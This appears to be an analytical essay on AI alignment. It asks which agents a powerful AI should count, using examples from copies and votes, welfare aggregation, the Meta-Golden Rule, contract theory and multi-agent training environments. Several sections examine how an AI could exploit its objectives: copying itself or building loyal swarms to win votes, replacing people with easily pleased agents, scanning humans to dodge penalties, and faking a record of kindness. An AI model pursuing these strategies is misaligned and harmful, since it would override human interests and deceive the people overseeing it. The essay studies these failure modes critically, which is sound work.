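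*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel and colleagues make agency depend on the observer's perspective. It instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with genuine agency only in the highest. This removes the observer from the definition, but requiring a minimum level of information processing is close to requiring a minimum level of capability. As with graded standing, someone could also later propose a fourth class that people don't reach.

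Dependence on a frame does little harm if the designers choose one frame and keep it. It becomes dangerous if the frame changes with the intelligence of whoever applies the test. Suppose the strong system, with a capability of 10, counts only agents with at least a fifth of its own capability. The threshold is then 2, so the middling system, at 3, counts and the weak one, at 1, does not. If the strong system upgrades itself to 20, the threshold rises to 4 and the middling system no longer counts either.

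This rule fails the capability swap, because swapping the capabilities of the middling and weak systems changes which of them counts. ozb's condition about help and harm has the same defect, because the more powerful an AI becomes, the fewer agents can help or harm it.

Designers could avoid this with a fixed threshold low enough to include infants, or with explicit labels for those who count. The commenter on *half baked alignment idea* also questioned labels, which are easy to attach in a simulation but hard to assign correctly to every human in the real world.

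### Copies and votes

Counting agents requires knowing where one ends and the next begins. With a language model, the agent might be the file of weights, a single conversation, or all the conversations running on those weights at once.

When a human and a robot have the same utility function, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. If we counted agents this way, an AI would gain nothing by copying itself, because copies that shared a goal would be one agent. But a person and a perfectly loyal assistant would also be one agent, and so would all the systems at the solar plant if each maximised total welfare.

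Counting each running copy separately creates a different problem, because an AI can gain a majority by copying itself. If ten people and one AI have one vote each, and the AI makes ten copies of itself, the AI and its copies hold 11 of the 21 votes, even though intelligence gets no extra weight. The commenter who doubted that we could say what counts as an agent described a version that takes fewer resources, in which a clever AI builds a swarm of small, stupid AIs that always support it and vote out anyone it dislikes.

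Giving each agent one vote passes the capability swap if the list of agents is fixed, but a capable agent can lengthen the list by copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can reproduce as fast as hardware allows, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime.

### Creating satisfied agents

The same thing can happen when the objective is welfare. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 5, and the AI can create digital agents that are easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. The table shows what happens when the AI adds 100 such agents or replaces the people with them.

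| Outcome | Total | Average | Change for the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 5 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Add 100 agents at 1 | 150 | about 1.4 | 0 |
| Add 100 agents at 9 | 950 | about 8.6 | 0 |
| Replace the people with 100 agents at 1 | 100 | 1 | −50 |
| Replace the people with 100 agents at 9 | 900 | 9 | −50 |

On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, the AI should add the agents in either case. If there isn't enough power for both groups, it should replace the people even if each agent's welfare is only 1, because the agents' total would be 100 and the people's is 50. The trade could be more lopsided. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year.

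The average view rules out adding agents at 1 but still favours adding them at 9. Once they exist, the average would rise from 8.6 to 9 if the ten people painlessly disappeared, so an AI with this objective would have a reason to get rid of anyone below the average, even someone with a good life.

Person-affecting views judge an outcome by how it affects particular individuals, and on many of them, creating a happy being does not benefit that being. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, whether to create digital minds then depends on whether doing so benefits those who already exist. Adding the 100 agents is neutral if the people lose nothing, and replacing the people is bad because they lose everything and nobody who already exists gains. This view protects people best of the three, but only in decisions about whether to create the agents. If someone creates the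 agents anyway, at 1 unit each, and a later shortage threatens both groups, the agents have 100 units to lose and the people have 50.

Person-affecting views also allow the AI to benefit itself, since it already exists. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind with enough hardware could experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

Inequality aversion doesn't reliably help. If we add up the square roots of welfare, the ten people at 5 contribute about 22 and the 100 agents at 1 contribute another 100, so the sum still favors adding the agents. A rule based only on the welfare of the worst-off does exclude the agents at 1, since the minimum would fall from 5 to 1, but it doesn't exclude agents at 9.

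ozb took the problem seriously, comparing such an AI to a caricature of a politician who brings in immigrants for their votes at the expense of existing citizens. ozb's tentative reply was that creating happy agents would not work as a strategy in the training simulation, so the AI might not try it. That is weak reassurance, because the AI would have had no practice at turning the strategy down when it did work.

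In *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, Pumo bases standing on agency and so has to address the possibility of a universe full of tiny functions that get instant rewards. Pumo answers that agency does not simply add up. If someone took a human apart and kept every cell alive in its own box, no number of boxes would add up to the choices open to the whole person. This argument avoids favoring such a universe by valuing what a system can do. Pumo also accepts that when only one of two beings can survive, we should prefer the smarter one, other things being equal, so an objective built this way would not be capability-neutral.

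### Votes for humans only

Another commenter on *half baked alignment idea* proposed to give each human one vote and AIs none, so that AIs would have only the authority that humans entrusted to them. The AI in the example could then make a thousand copies of itself without gaining a vote.

The rule passes the capability swap because making the humans cleverer or the AI duller does not change how many votes each has. A brilliant human and a slow one both have one vote, and a brilliant AI has none. However, the rule is not impartial between humans and AIs. If votes also determined whose interests mattered, an AI that could suffer would have no claim of its own. Designers can decide separately who votes and whose interests matter. Infants, for example, have no vote, but their parents are supposed to consider their interests when voting.

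The larger problem is that votes measure influence poorly when one side is much better at persuasion. An AI that can't vote could still win over six of the ten people. The rule also needs a definition of "human", which would become contentious if people could run as software.

### Penalties for killing agents that cannot be copied

ozb later decided that the training had to favour humans explicitly. Some agents in the simulation would be copyable and would come back after death, and others would not. Every agent would lose points whenever an agent of the non-copyable kind was harmed or died. ozb then narrowed the penalty to killing, and left other kinds of harm to a general bias towards cooperation. The penalty is meant to justify humans in putting human lives first, since an AI might otherwise see them as enemies for shutting AIs down.

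The penalty makes sense because killing someone who has no backup destroys something that nobody can restore. But under the first wording, every birth of a non-copyable agent meant a future death and so a penalty, which would have given the AI a reason to discourage births. Limiting the penalty to killing removes most of that incentive.

The penalty gives the AI no reward for making copies, but it doesn't cancel any reward that the rest of the objective offers for creating happy agents. It also ignores what a copyable agent loses when it dies. An agent restored from last month's backup loses that month, and having a backup doesn't prevent or undo pain. If technology ever made people copyable, the penalty would no longer protect them. An AI could reduce its expected penalties by scanning people first.

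The penalty depends on how easily a being can be copied, not on its intelligence, so it can treat dull and brilliant humans alike, and it protects neither dull nor brilliant programs. Without a further test for agents, it would also protect ants, since nobody can copy an ant. Pumo likewise gives less priority to beings that are easy to copy, but weighs this against the extra priority it gives to intelligence, so a clever program with many copies might rank below a less intelligent being that nobody could restore.

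### Sharing one weight among copies

The most direct fix is to give each group of copies one weight to divide among themselves. The AI and its ten copies would then have 1/11 of a vote each, which leaves the people with 10 votes out of 11. If the 100 agents at 1 were all copies of each other, they would add 1 to the total instead of 100. This rule also passes the capability swap and removes the advantage of being able to copy oneself.

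Making copies share one vote requires a way to tell a copy from a new individual. Shulman and Bostrom allow that an almost exact copy might be a distinct person or only another instance of the original. If small differences are enough to make a copy distinct, an AI can give each copy a slightly different memory and collect a full vote for each. If they are not, two copies that have lived apart for twenty years may still have to share one vote, although identical twins each get their own. Designers could divide an AI's vote among everything it creates, similar or not, but the same rule would make human parents share their votes with their children.

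Sharing weights is more troubling when it applies to welfare. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case in which humanity lives in one of 100 identical simulations that stay in step, and the organisation running them is short of money. It could shut down all but one. With shared weights, this does no harm, and some people may accept that because the same lives continue in the remaining simulation. But shared weights also imply that torturing 100 identical copies is no worse than torturing one, and that secretly copying a person would halve how much the original counted.

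*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* distinguishes a single being that outweighs each person from a crowd that outweighs people by numbers. Splitting one weight among copies addresses only crowds of copies. A more capable AI could still design 100 agents with nothing in common, each with a full weight, which the people at the plant could not do.

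## Treating the weaker as one would want the stronger to treat oneself

A rule for counting agents gives a powerful system no reason to adopt it. ozb's original request hinted at a reason by asking for a system that would treat people as it would want an even smarter being to treat it. A superintelligence might one day meet something stronger than itself, so kindness to people could serve as insurance against mistreatment.

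### The rule from Seneca to Good

The Roman philosopher Seneca gave this advice around 64 AD in Letter 47, which told his friend Lucilius how to treat slaves. An older English translation, *On Master and Slave*, gives the core of it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters."

If a reader objects that he has no master, Seneca answers that he may have one yet, as Plato and King Croesus eventually did. Seneca had also seen a man waiting outside the house of his former slave Callistus, whom the man had once put up for sale. Callistus let other visitors in but kept him out.

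These examples support different conclusions. Callistus was repaying an injury to himself, so his story warns against mistreating people who may become powerful. Seneca asks the reader to remember, whenever he thinks of his power over a slave, that a master could have just as much power over him. That master would be a stranger who might neither know nor care how the reader had treated his slaves, and Seneca never claims that he would care.

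The letter also argues that cruel masters turn their slaves into enemies, whereas slaves who could once talk freely with their masters were ready to die for them. It adds that a slave comes from the same stock as his owner, breathes the same air and dies the same death. But it does not ask Lucilius to free anyone, so the rule makes the hierarchy less harsh and leaves it in place.

The ordinary Golden Rule, to treat others as we want them to treat us, covered a very narrow social circle in the cultures where it arose, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*. Seneca applied his version across a wide gap in rank, but only among humans.

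The British mathematician I. J. Good seems to have taken it further. In a 1993 symposium essay, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, credited him with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." This differs from the older translation of Seneca by one word. Vinge said in a note that he couldn't find where Good had written the rule and only remembered hearing of it sometime in the 1960s. The wording is therefore Vinge's, and any link between Good and Seneca is a guess. Vinge left the rule out of another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), but kept the worry behind it, asking readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals.

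Good (1980) came close to this idea in *The Chief Entities*, where he imagined people finding robots on the far side of the moon. He thought we would be tempted to destroy most of the robots if they seemed dangerous, and would feel less guilty about it if we believed they weren't conscious. He expected fear of retaliation to shape galactic politics more than ethics would, at least until humanity matured.

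Vinge's note also mentions metalaw, a set of proposed rules for dealing with extraterrestrials. Time reported that its founder, the lawyer Andrew Haley, told an astronautical congress that treating others as we would like to be treated may not work with beings different in kind. He said we should treat them as *they* want to be treated. Bohlander notes in *Metalaw* that the early version of this rule assumed full equality between humans and extraterrestrials.

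Haley's correction also matters for AI. A superintelligence might want nothing from its superiors except spare processors and an uninterrupted power supply. If it gave people only what it would want for itself, they would starve.

Vinge called the Meta-Golden Rule wonderful and paradoxical. He said most of his friends didn't believe it, because its payoff in game theory is so hard to spell out.

### Why contract theories leave out the weak

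An older way to show that self-interested agents should treat each other well is to imagine them making an agreement. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. Everyone therefore has reason to accept rules that keep the peace.

Hobbes also wrote that if this equality did not hold and one man had irresistible power, there would be no reason for that man not to rule everyone else as he saw fit. Hobbes used the point to explain God's authority, but it applies just as well to a superintelligence that no human alliance could threaten.

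In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property against our will. Their gentle treatment would depend on our compassion, so a system without compassion would have no reason to provide it.

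David Gauthier developed the most detailed modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He treats morality as the outcome of a bargain in which each party gives up some freedom and gains more from cooperating than it would get alone. Those with nothing to offer are left out. Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He also accepts that where parties are very unequal, the stronger may do best by coercing the weaker, and that under his theory the stronger then has no reason to stop.

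Suppose the strong system at the solar plant can reach a welfare of 9 without help. Repairs by the middling system would create 3 more units for the two of them to share, so they have something to bargain over. The weak system's routines add nothing, so nobody would lose anything if it refused to cooperate. A bargain that divides only the gains from cooperation therefore gives the weak system no share.

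*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* warns that intelligent machines would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among members of society. It proposes regulating the machines' motives, because designers can choose these, unlike the competitive motives that humans evolved with. People would then rely on those motives for good treatment, rather than on a bargain with the machines.

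The Meta-Golden Rule tries to avoid the problem by adding a third, still stronger agent. Anything the strong system gets in return for treating the weak one well comes from that agent, so in principle even a completely useless creature could benefit.

### The argument for kindness as insurance

Forum writers have recently tried to supply the payoff that Vinge found missing. In one version, each civilisation in a chain discovers a weaker one and is later discovered by a stronger one. If the stronger civilisation exploits the weaker, it gets 3 and the weaker gets 0. If it is kind, both get 2. A civilisation in the middle of the chain is in both positions, so it gets a total of 4 if everyone is kind and 3 if everyone exploits.

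No civilisation in the chain can punish the one that exploited it, so kindness needs a rule that makes later treatment depend on earlier conduct. The proposed rule is to treat a weaker civilisation at least as well as it treated those weaker still. If everyone above follows this rule, a civilisation that exploits its neighbour will suffer for it. But universal exploitation is also stable, because a single kind civilisation would give up a payoff of 1 and get nothing back.

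The general argument has four premises:

1. I may meet someone stronger than I am.
2. They will know how I treated those weaker than me.
3. They will treat me better if I was kind.
4. What I can expect to gain from this is more than kindness costs me.

Several writers have argued that stronger agents exist. Good reasoned that our galaxy probably has at least a billion planetary systems, and that nearly all the civilisations as advanced as ours reached that level many millions of years ago. Even if only a tenth of them formed a planetary government, and only a tenth of those avoided using up their resources, many would survive. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* says that human civilisation is most likely not alone. It uses "cosmic host" to mean whoever's preferences dominate at the largest scale, which could include galactic civilisations, superintelligences or beings running our world as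 a simulation. *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations* reports a general view that anyone we meet will probably be much more or much less advanced than we are.

The evidence for all this is weak. Good took our survival as strong evidence that the galaxy's rulers are peaceful, but we would also have survived if there were no rulers. Aliens might be very rare, or too far away ever to reach us.

Another problem is that stronger beings may not know how a system treated weaker ones. Beings who simulated our world could check directly, but a visitor arriving after a million years would have to rely on whatever records the system chose to preserve. A system that had destroyed humanity could fake a history of kindness, or claim it never had weaker neighbours. Defenders of the argument hope that advanced agents could develop reliable ways to investigate and prove past conduct.

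Even a stronger agent that knows how we treat weaker beings may not reward kindness. Philosophy Now's *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* describes a popular thought experiment in which powerful aliens see humans exploiting animals and follow our example by exploiting us. The story may make us reconsider how we treat animals, but it works as a prediction only if the aliens care about consistency. Aliens who only wanted our planet would take it however we treated animals.

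### An illustrative model

These premises fit into one inequality. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers. Helping the weak pays when

$$d \cdot p \cdot q \cdot b > c$$

Here $c$ is what an agent loses by helping now, and $b$ is the later benefit from a stronger agent that rewards kindness. The discount $d$ is how much a later benefit is worth compared with the same benefit today. $p$ is the chance of meeting a stronger agent, and $q$ is the chance that it rewards kindness if they meet. If a stronger agent has a 0.4 chance of finding out what happened, and a 0.5 chance of rewarding kindness once it knows, then $q$ is 0.2.

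Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1, the later benefit is 20 and the discount is 0.9. The table shows how the result changes with the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Expected gain | Cost | Does helping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ = 0.5, $q$ = 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | Yes |
| $p$ = 0.05, $q$ = 0.2 | 0.18 | 1 | No |
| $p$ = 0.05, $q$ = 0.2, cheaper help | 0.18 | 0.1 | Yes |
| $p$ = 0.5, $q$ = 0.2, with a 0.15 chance of an equal penalty for kindness | 0.45 | 1 | No |

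At a cost of 1, kindness is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting someone stronger is above about 0.28. The chain of civilisations fits the same formula with $c$ = 1, $b$ = 2 and $d$ = $q$ = 1, so kindness is worthwhile there only if a civilisation thinks it is more likely than not to meet a stronger one.

The inequality resembles a result about indirect reciprocity, where people help those who have helped others. Martin Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) gives the condition that the chance of knowing someone's reputation must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit. The inequality here becomes the same condition when $d$ and $p$ are 1, with $q$ as that chance. But the players in such models are usually interchangeable and any of them may need help next, which is very different from the position of a superintelligence among people.

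Defenders of the argument usually rely on protection taking few resources, since a system spreading through the galaxy could set aside a small area for humans and lose very little. The low-cost row of the table supports them, but with these numbers, a system that puts the chance of a meeting at 0.05 will devote at most 0.18 to people, however much they need. Good imagined humans living in a galactic zoo and remarked that a preserve is better than a jungle. Protecting humans as a form of insurance may give them no more than such a preserve.

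The discount matters a great deal if the meeting is far away. If it is a million years (10,000 centuries) away, a system that discounts the future by 1% per century would value the reward at less than $10^{-43}$ of its undiscounted value. To keep $d$ at 0.9, the system would have to discount by only about 0.001% per century. Good's scenario avoids the long wait, because he thought the stronger beings would have to reveal themselves soon after humans built an ultraintelligent machine.

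The bottom row has the same problem as Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. Other gods might reward other things, and an unknown stronger agent might likewise prefer those who share its values or who used their resources efficiently. It might regard a reserve full of humans as waste. A stronger agent that is kind to everyone adds nothing to the incentive either, because it would treat the strong system the same way whatever that system did. Only agents whose treatment of the strong system *depends* on how that system treated people count towards $q$.

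### How the argument unravels from the top

Suppose all agents know their rank. The strongest has nobody above it, so its $p$ is 0 and it gains nothing by rewarding anyone. The next strongest can expect no reward from the strongest, so its $q$ is 0 and it has no reason to be kind either. Each agent below can work this out in turn, down to the weakest pair, so no purely self-interested agent helps anyone.

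Defenders reply that no agent can be sure it is the strongest. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so a system built on Earth would have to assume that nobody elsewhere had a head start and that it wasn't in a simulation. This reply does answer the strict version of the argument. With the other numbers unchanged, even the strongest agent will still be kind if it puts the chance of a superior above 0.28.

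As an agent grows stronger, though, it may have less doubt about whether a stronger one exists. An agent that has explored half a galaxy and found nobody has better evidence that it is alone than one that has never left its planet. The agents most able to reward the strong system therefore have the least reason to fear a stronger agent themselves. This lowers $q$ for the strong system even if its own $p$ stays high, and the system can foresee that.

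The unravelling also stops if some powerful agents reward kindness for reasons other than self-interest. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson proved a similar result for repeated games with a known last round. Two selfish players who are sure of each other's selfishness never cooperate, but a small chance that one of them is committed to returning cooperation can make both cooperate for most of the game. Similarly, a strong system might be kind out of prudence because a few stronger agents might really care about the weak, but its prudence then depends on other agents having that concern.

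A strong system could also break the chain by proposing that the rule protect only agents above human level. Defenders of the rule answer that a stronger agent could then draw its own line above the strong system. That is a good reply if each agent draws the line just below itself, but it is less convincing if there is a natural place for the line between people and the strong system, such as the ability to prove that one will keep an agreement. Every powerful agent could accept that line without fearing the loss of its own protection, and the rule would no longer protect people.

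### Agents that reason alike

The superrational version of the argument is meant to work without reputation. Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term in 1983 while writing about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. He argued that if two players are equally rational and know it, they will make the same choice, so they should compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and therefore cooperate.

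Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice to cooperate or defect that applied to all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Instead, fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Hofstadter had picked friends he expected to reason well, and had hoped they would cooperate.

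For unequal agents, the idea is that a strong system deciding how to treat people is in the same position as a still stronger agent deciding how to treat that system. If the two reason alike, the strong system's kindness is evidence that the stronger agent will be kind, even if the stronger agent knows nothing about the past. Suppose the stronger agent's chance of being kind is 0.6 if the strong system is kind and 0.4 if it isn't. The difference, 0.2, replaces $q$ in the inequality, and with $p$ at 0.5 the expected gain is again 1.8.

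This is a form of acausal cooperation, in which agents coordinate through similar reasoning without affecting each other. Caspar Oesterheld developed a large-scale version in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). A big enough universe, or collection of universes, will contain many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. Oesterheld argues that we should give some weight to what they want, because our doing so is evidence that they will do the same for us, even without direct repayment.

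The strongest agent remains a problem, because once it knows its rank it no longer faces the same decision as the others. Some decision theorists avoid this by having an agent follow whichever policy it would have chosen before learning its situation. Suppose it has an even chance of being the strong party or the weak one. If a policy of kindness loses it 1 point when it is strong and gains it 20 when it is weak, its average gain is 9.5. An agent that follows this policy after learning that it is the strongest will help people, even though it can no longer benefit.

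This resembles Rawls's device of choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society. But Rawls uses that ignorance to represent fairness, and a self-interested system has no obvious reason to adopt it. The strong system at the solar plant always knew that it would not be the weak one. Unless it already reasons in this way, it can refuse to give anything up to protect itself against being weak.

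### Whether people could take part

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the hopeful reading in *Decision Theory Does Not Imply That We Get to Have Nice Things* (2022). An agent with a good decision theory cooperates when that gets it more of what it wants, but the theory does not make its goals kinder. Two such agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each can tell that the other's choice depends on its own. People can't inspect a superintelligence's reasoning well enough to make their choices depend on its choice. The system would get whatever people were going to give it whether or not it cooperated, so it would do better by defecting.

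Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, the natural result would be for them to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Oesterheld's own account also suggests this, since an agent gains from this kind of cooperation only by helping others who would cooperate on the same basis.

A defender of the Meta-Golden Rule can reply that the reward was never supposed to come from people, so it doesn't matter that they can't bargain. This answers Soares's objection as far as direct deals with humanity are concerned, but it doesn't explain why stronger agents would choose a rule that protects bystanders. A rule that protected only fellow cooperators would take fewer resources and keep the strong system just as safe. Perhaps many of the stronger agents care about beings like us, and a system that wanted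 to cooperate with them would have to look after us for their sake, but this again relies on concern that the argument hasn't explained.

One critic asked whether humans reliably trade with mosquitoes or buffalo. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, addressed a similar comparison in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023). Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning places that are hard to reach, and Grace argues that we don't trade with them mainly because we can't talk to them. A superintelligence could talk to people. But communication would help only while human work was worth more to the system than the resources people used, and a system that could build better workers might have no use for human work.

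The comparison with mosquitoes is a stronger objection to the argument for kindness than to the argument for trade. The Meta-Golden Rule doesn't require mosquitoes to trade, so if the argument for kindness were sound, humans would already have a reason to be kind to them in case something stronger is watching. Almost nobody acts on that reason. People may be bad at this kind of reasoning, but we have no example yet of an agent that found it persuasive enough to change how it treated creatures that could do nothing for it.

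The rule could also work to our disadvantage. A system that treats weaker agents the way those agents treated others weaker than themselves would consider how people have treated animals, and might conclude that it was free to do whatever it liked with us.

### Prudence or concern

Even if every premise holds, a system that helps people for these reasons values them as a means. If it learned for certain that nobody stronger would ever come, it would have no more reason to help them than the selfish system at the solar plant had after it built its own pump. It would also have no reason to prevent suffering that no stronger agent could detect. In the superrational version, it could be kind even in secret, but only while it believed its choice was evidence about how others would treat it.

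This problem gets worse each time the strong system upgrades itself, because fewer agents can then be stronger than it is. As $p$ falls, the system has less reason to treat weaker agents well as insurance, so people would have the least protection from the system most capable of harming them.

Treating the weaker well as insurance against meeting someone stronger still has some use, because it gives even a selfish system a reason to hesitate before doing something irreversible. Some defenders suggest designing the system to always expect to meet someone stronger, though a very capable system might come to see that expectation as a mistake. Two separate questions are whether training could produce such a motive by making strong agents meet stronger ones, and whether the motive would last after deployment.

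Seneca's instruction to imagine a master with the same power over oneself can also help a master notice what the slave feels. Read that way, it doesn't depend on the odds of ever having a master, so it would apply even to the strongest agent in the universe. But it would influence only an agent that already cared, at least a little, about what it noticed.

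## Training environments in which strong agents need weak ones

ozb hoped that training could make agents care in this way. The proposal was to raise them in a simulated world where the strong cannot eat without help from the weak, and where anyone who mistreats a weaker agent eventually suffers for it. The natural tool is multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by reward in an environment they share. The proposal came without code or results, but researchers have studied several of its parts separately.

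### The simulated world

The agents differ wildly in intelligence, so almost every one of them can expect to meet another that is much smarter. Several agents must work together to get food. Those who cooperate have more than enough, and nobody can steal. Wild animals, disease and hard conditions, rather than hunger, limit the population, because ozb thinks real altruism develops best where cooperation greatly benefits agents and they have little to fight over.

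Weak agents can also join forces to defeat a strong one, and all the agents learn to spot and stop newcomers who would upset this balance. How well these alliances protect the weak depends on how the agents' strengths combine. If strengths simply add, nine level-1 agents can beat one level-8 agent, but it takes 81 to beat one level-80 agent.

Sometimes one agent is the smartest, until a smarter one arrives and treats it according to how it treated less intelligent agents. An agent in this environment would learn from experience that it does meet stronger agents, whereas a real superintelligence could only guess whether it ever would. Agents that die come back without knowing in advance how intelligent they will be.

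ozb later added visible traits that designers hand out at random, so that agents learn to judge each other by their choices and not by their looks. Agents might even experience discrimination themselves, to learn that it is bad.

This training would produce a "conscience" that stays fixed afterwards and sets goals for a separate "brain", such as a language model. The brain keeps learning and may well be smarter than the conscience, so ozb would pair consciences and brains of many different ability levels during training.

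One commenter on *half baked alignment idea* thought the wide range of intelligence among agents might be harmful, because a few very smart ones could take over before the others noticed. The commenter preferred agents of roughly equal power, or very smart agents with little authority who could raise an alarm. ozb replied that each agent should find at least a few others near its own level. Making all agents equal would be safer inside the simulation, but then strong agents would never practise dealing with weak ones.

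### Rebirth as a veil of ignorance

Rebirth resembles Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Someone who could end up in any position has a reason to reject rules that ruin those at the bottom. Rebirth makes part of the thought experiment real, because an agent's future reward depends on a position it cannot foresee.

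Suppose a group has one strong agent and two weak ones. If the strong one exploits the others, it gets 9 and they get nothing. If it shares, each gets 4. An agent with an equal chance of being any of the three would get 3 on average under exploitation and 4 under sharing, so it should prefer a world in which the strong share.

That preference depends on the payoffs. If exploitation brought the strong agent 15, it would be worth 5 on average, and the agent should prefer it to sharing. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect the worst-off position, while the economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise the average. Training an agent to collect as much reward as possible over many lives gives Harsanyi's answer. Designers could move the agent towards Rawls's answer by rewarding each life with the square root of what the agent ate, which would make sharing worth 2 and exploitation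 about 1.3. They must also choose the odds of rebirth carefully, because with the original payoffs and no square root, an agent with an even chance of returning as the strong one should favour exploitation, by 4.5 to 4.

A bigger difficulty is that the veil covers only future lives. An agent born strong knows it is strong, and sharing loses it 5 points now. It gets something back only if its conduct in this life changes how others treat it in the next. A reputation that followed it from life to life would create that link, and so would a training method that scored the behaviour of the strong partly by what the same agent goes through when it is weak.

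Ordinary training does not automatically teach agents to cooperate. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained agents to play Coins, a two-player game in which each player has a different colour. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The agents practised against copies of themselves for 50 million steps. Agents rewarded only for their own score soon learned to pick up coins but never learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and their combined score stayed around zero.

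Each selfish agent was therefore harmed by a copy of itself throughout training, but this did not teach it restraint. Every grab still earned a point for the player who made it, and the loss fell on the other copy. Coins has no rebirth and its players are equals, so this is not a direct test of ozb's idea. But it suggests that experiencing both sides does not teach an agent restraint unless the training connects them.

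### Food that one agent cannot collect alone

Level-based foraging is a simple game in which agents of unequal ability may need each other. As *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it, agents move around a grid containing food, and each agent and each piece of food has a level. Agents next to a piece of food can collect it if their combined levels are at least the food's level.

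Suppose a strong agent has level 8 and two weak agents have level 1 each. The strong agent can collect food of level 6 alone. The weak agents have a combined level of only 2, so they can't collect it themselves, and the strong agent doesn't need their help. Food of level 10 takes all three. But if the strong agent improves to level 9, it needs only one of the weak agents, and at level 10 it needs neither.

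The Shapley value, a standard tool in game theory, can measure how much the group depends on each agent. If the agents arrive at the food one at a time, the agent whose arrival makes the meal possible gets credit for it. An agent's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible arrival orders in which it gets the credit.

| What the food requires | Strong agent's level | Who can collect it | Strong agent's value | Each weak agent's value |
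|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels adding up to 6 | 8 | The strong agent alone | 1 | 0 |
| Levels adding up to 10 | 8 | Only all three together | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Levels adding up to 10 | 9 | The strong agent with either weak one | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Levels adding up to 10 | 10 | The strong agent alone | 1 | 0 |
| Two tokens from different agents | Any | Any two agents | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When the food is level 10, gaining just two levels takes the strong agent from needing every other agent to needing none. An environment like this teaches a strong agent to value weak ones only until it reaches a certain capability, which is poor preparation for superintelligence.

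Being necessary also doesn't guarantee weak agents a fair share of the reward. In the version of the game in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents who collect food together split the reward in proportion to their levels. If all three agents were needed to collect the food, the strong agent at level 8 would take 80% of the reward and each weak one would get 10%. At level 9, the strong agent would get 90% by working with one weak agent but only about 82% by working with both, so it would have a reason to leave one out. Designers who wanted to stop rewarding capability would have to change how agents divide the food as well as how they collect it.

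A training environment could keep weak agents necessary by making food harder to collect whenever an agent improves. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes a version of a foraging game in which the level of every piece of food equals the sum of all the agents' levels, so all the agents must work together to collect it. If a strong agent with two level-1 partners rises from level 8 to level 80, the food rises from level 10 to level 82, and the strong agent still needs both partners.

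*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a less reliable rule, setting the food's level to the sum of the three lowest agent levels so that no agent can collect it alone. This works when the agents have similar levels, but with one agent of level 8 and three of level 1, the food would have level 3 and the strong agent could collect it alone. Tasks outside games also rarely become harder because someone has become better at them.

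### Equal tokens

ozb suggested a requirement that has nothing to do with ability. Agents could vote on who gets food, or pay for it with tokens that each of them receives at a fixed rate. Suppose every agent gets one token a day and cannot give it away, and a meal costs two. An agent of level 8,000 still has only one token, so its need for a partner lasts however capable it becomes. (If agents could save tokens, one that waited a day could eat alone, so the two tokens must come from different agents.)

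In the three-agent case, shown in the last row of the table, any two agents can get a meal, so the strong agent's position is no better than anyone else's. Unlike in the bidding contest at the solar plant, intelligence doesn't give any agent more to spend.

Agents that need a partner to eat don't necessarily need a weak one. In a world with two strong agents and two weak ones, the strong can eat together every day and so can the weak. Nobody starves, but the strong never learn to get along with the weak. Requiring a token from every agent before any can eat would make the strong need the weak, but one spiteful or broken agent could then starve all the others.

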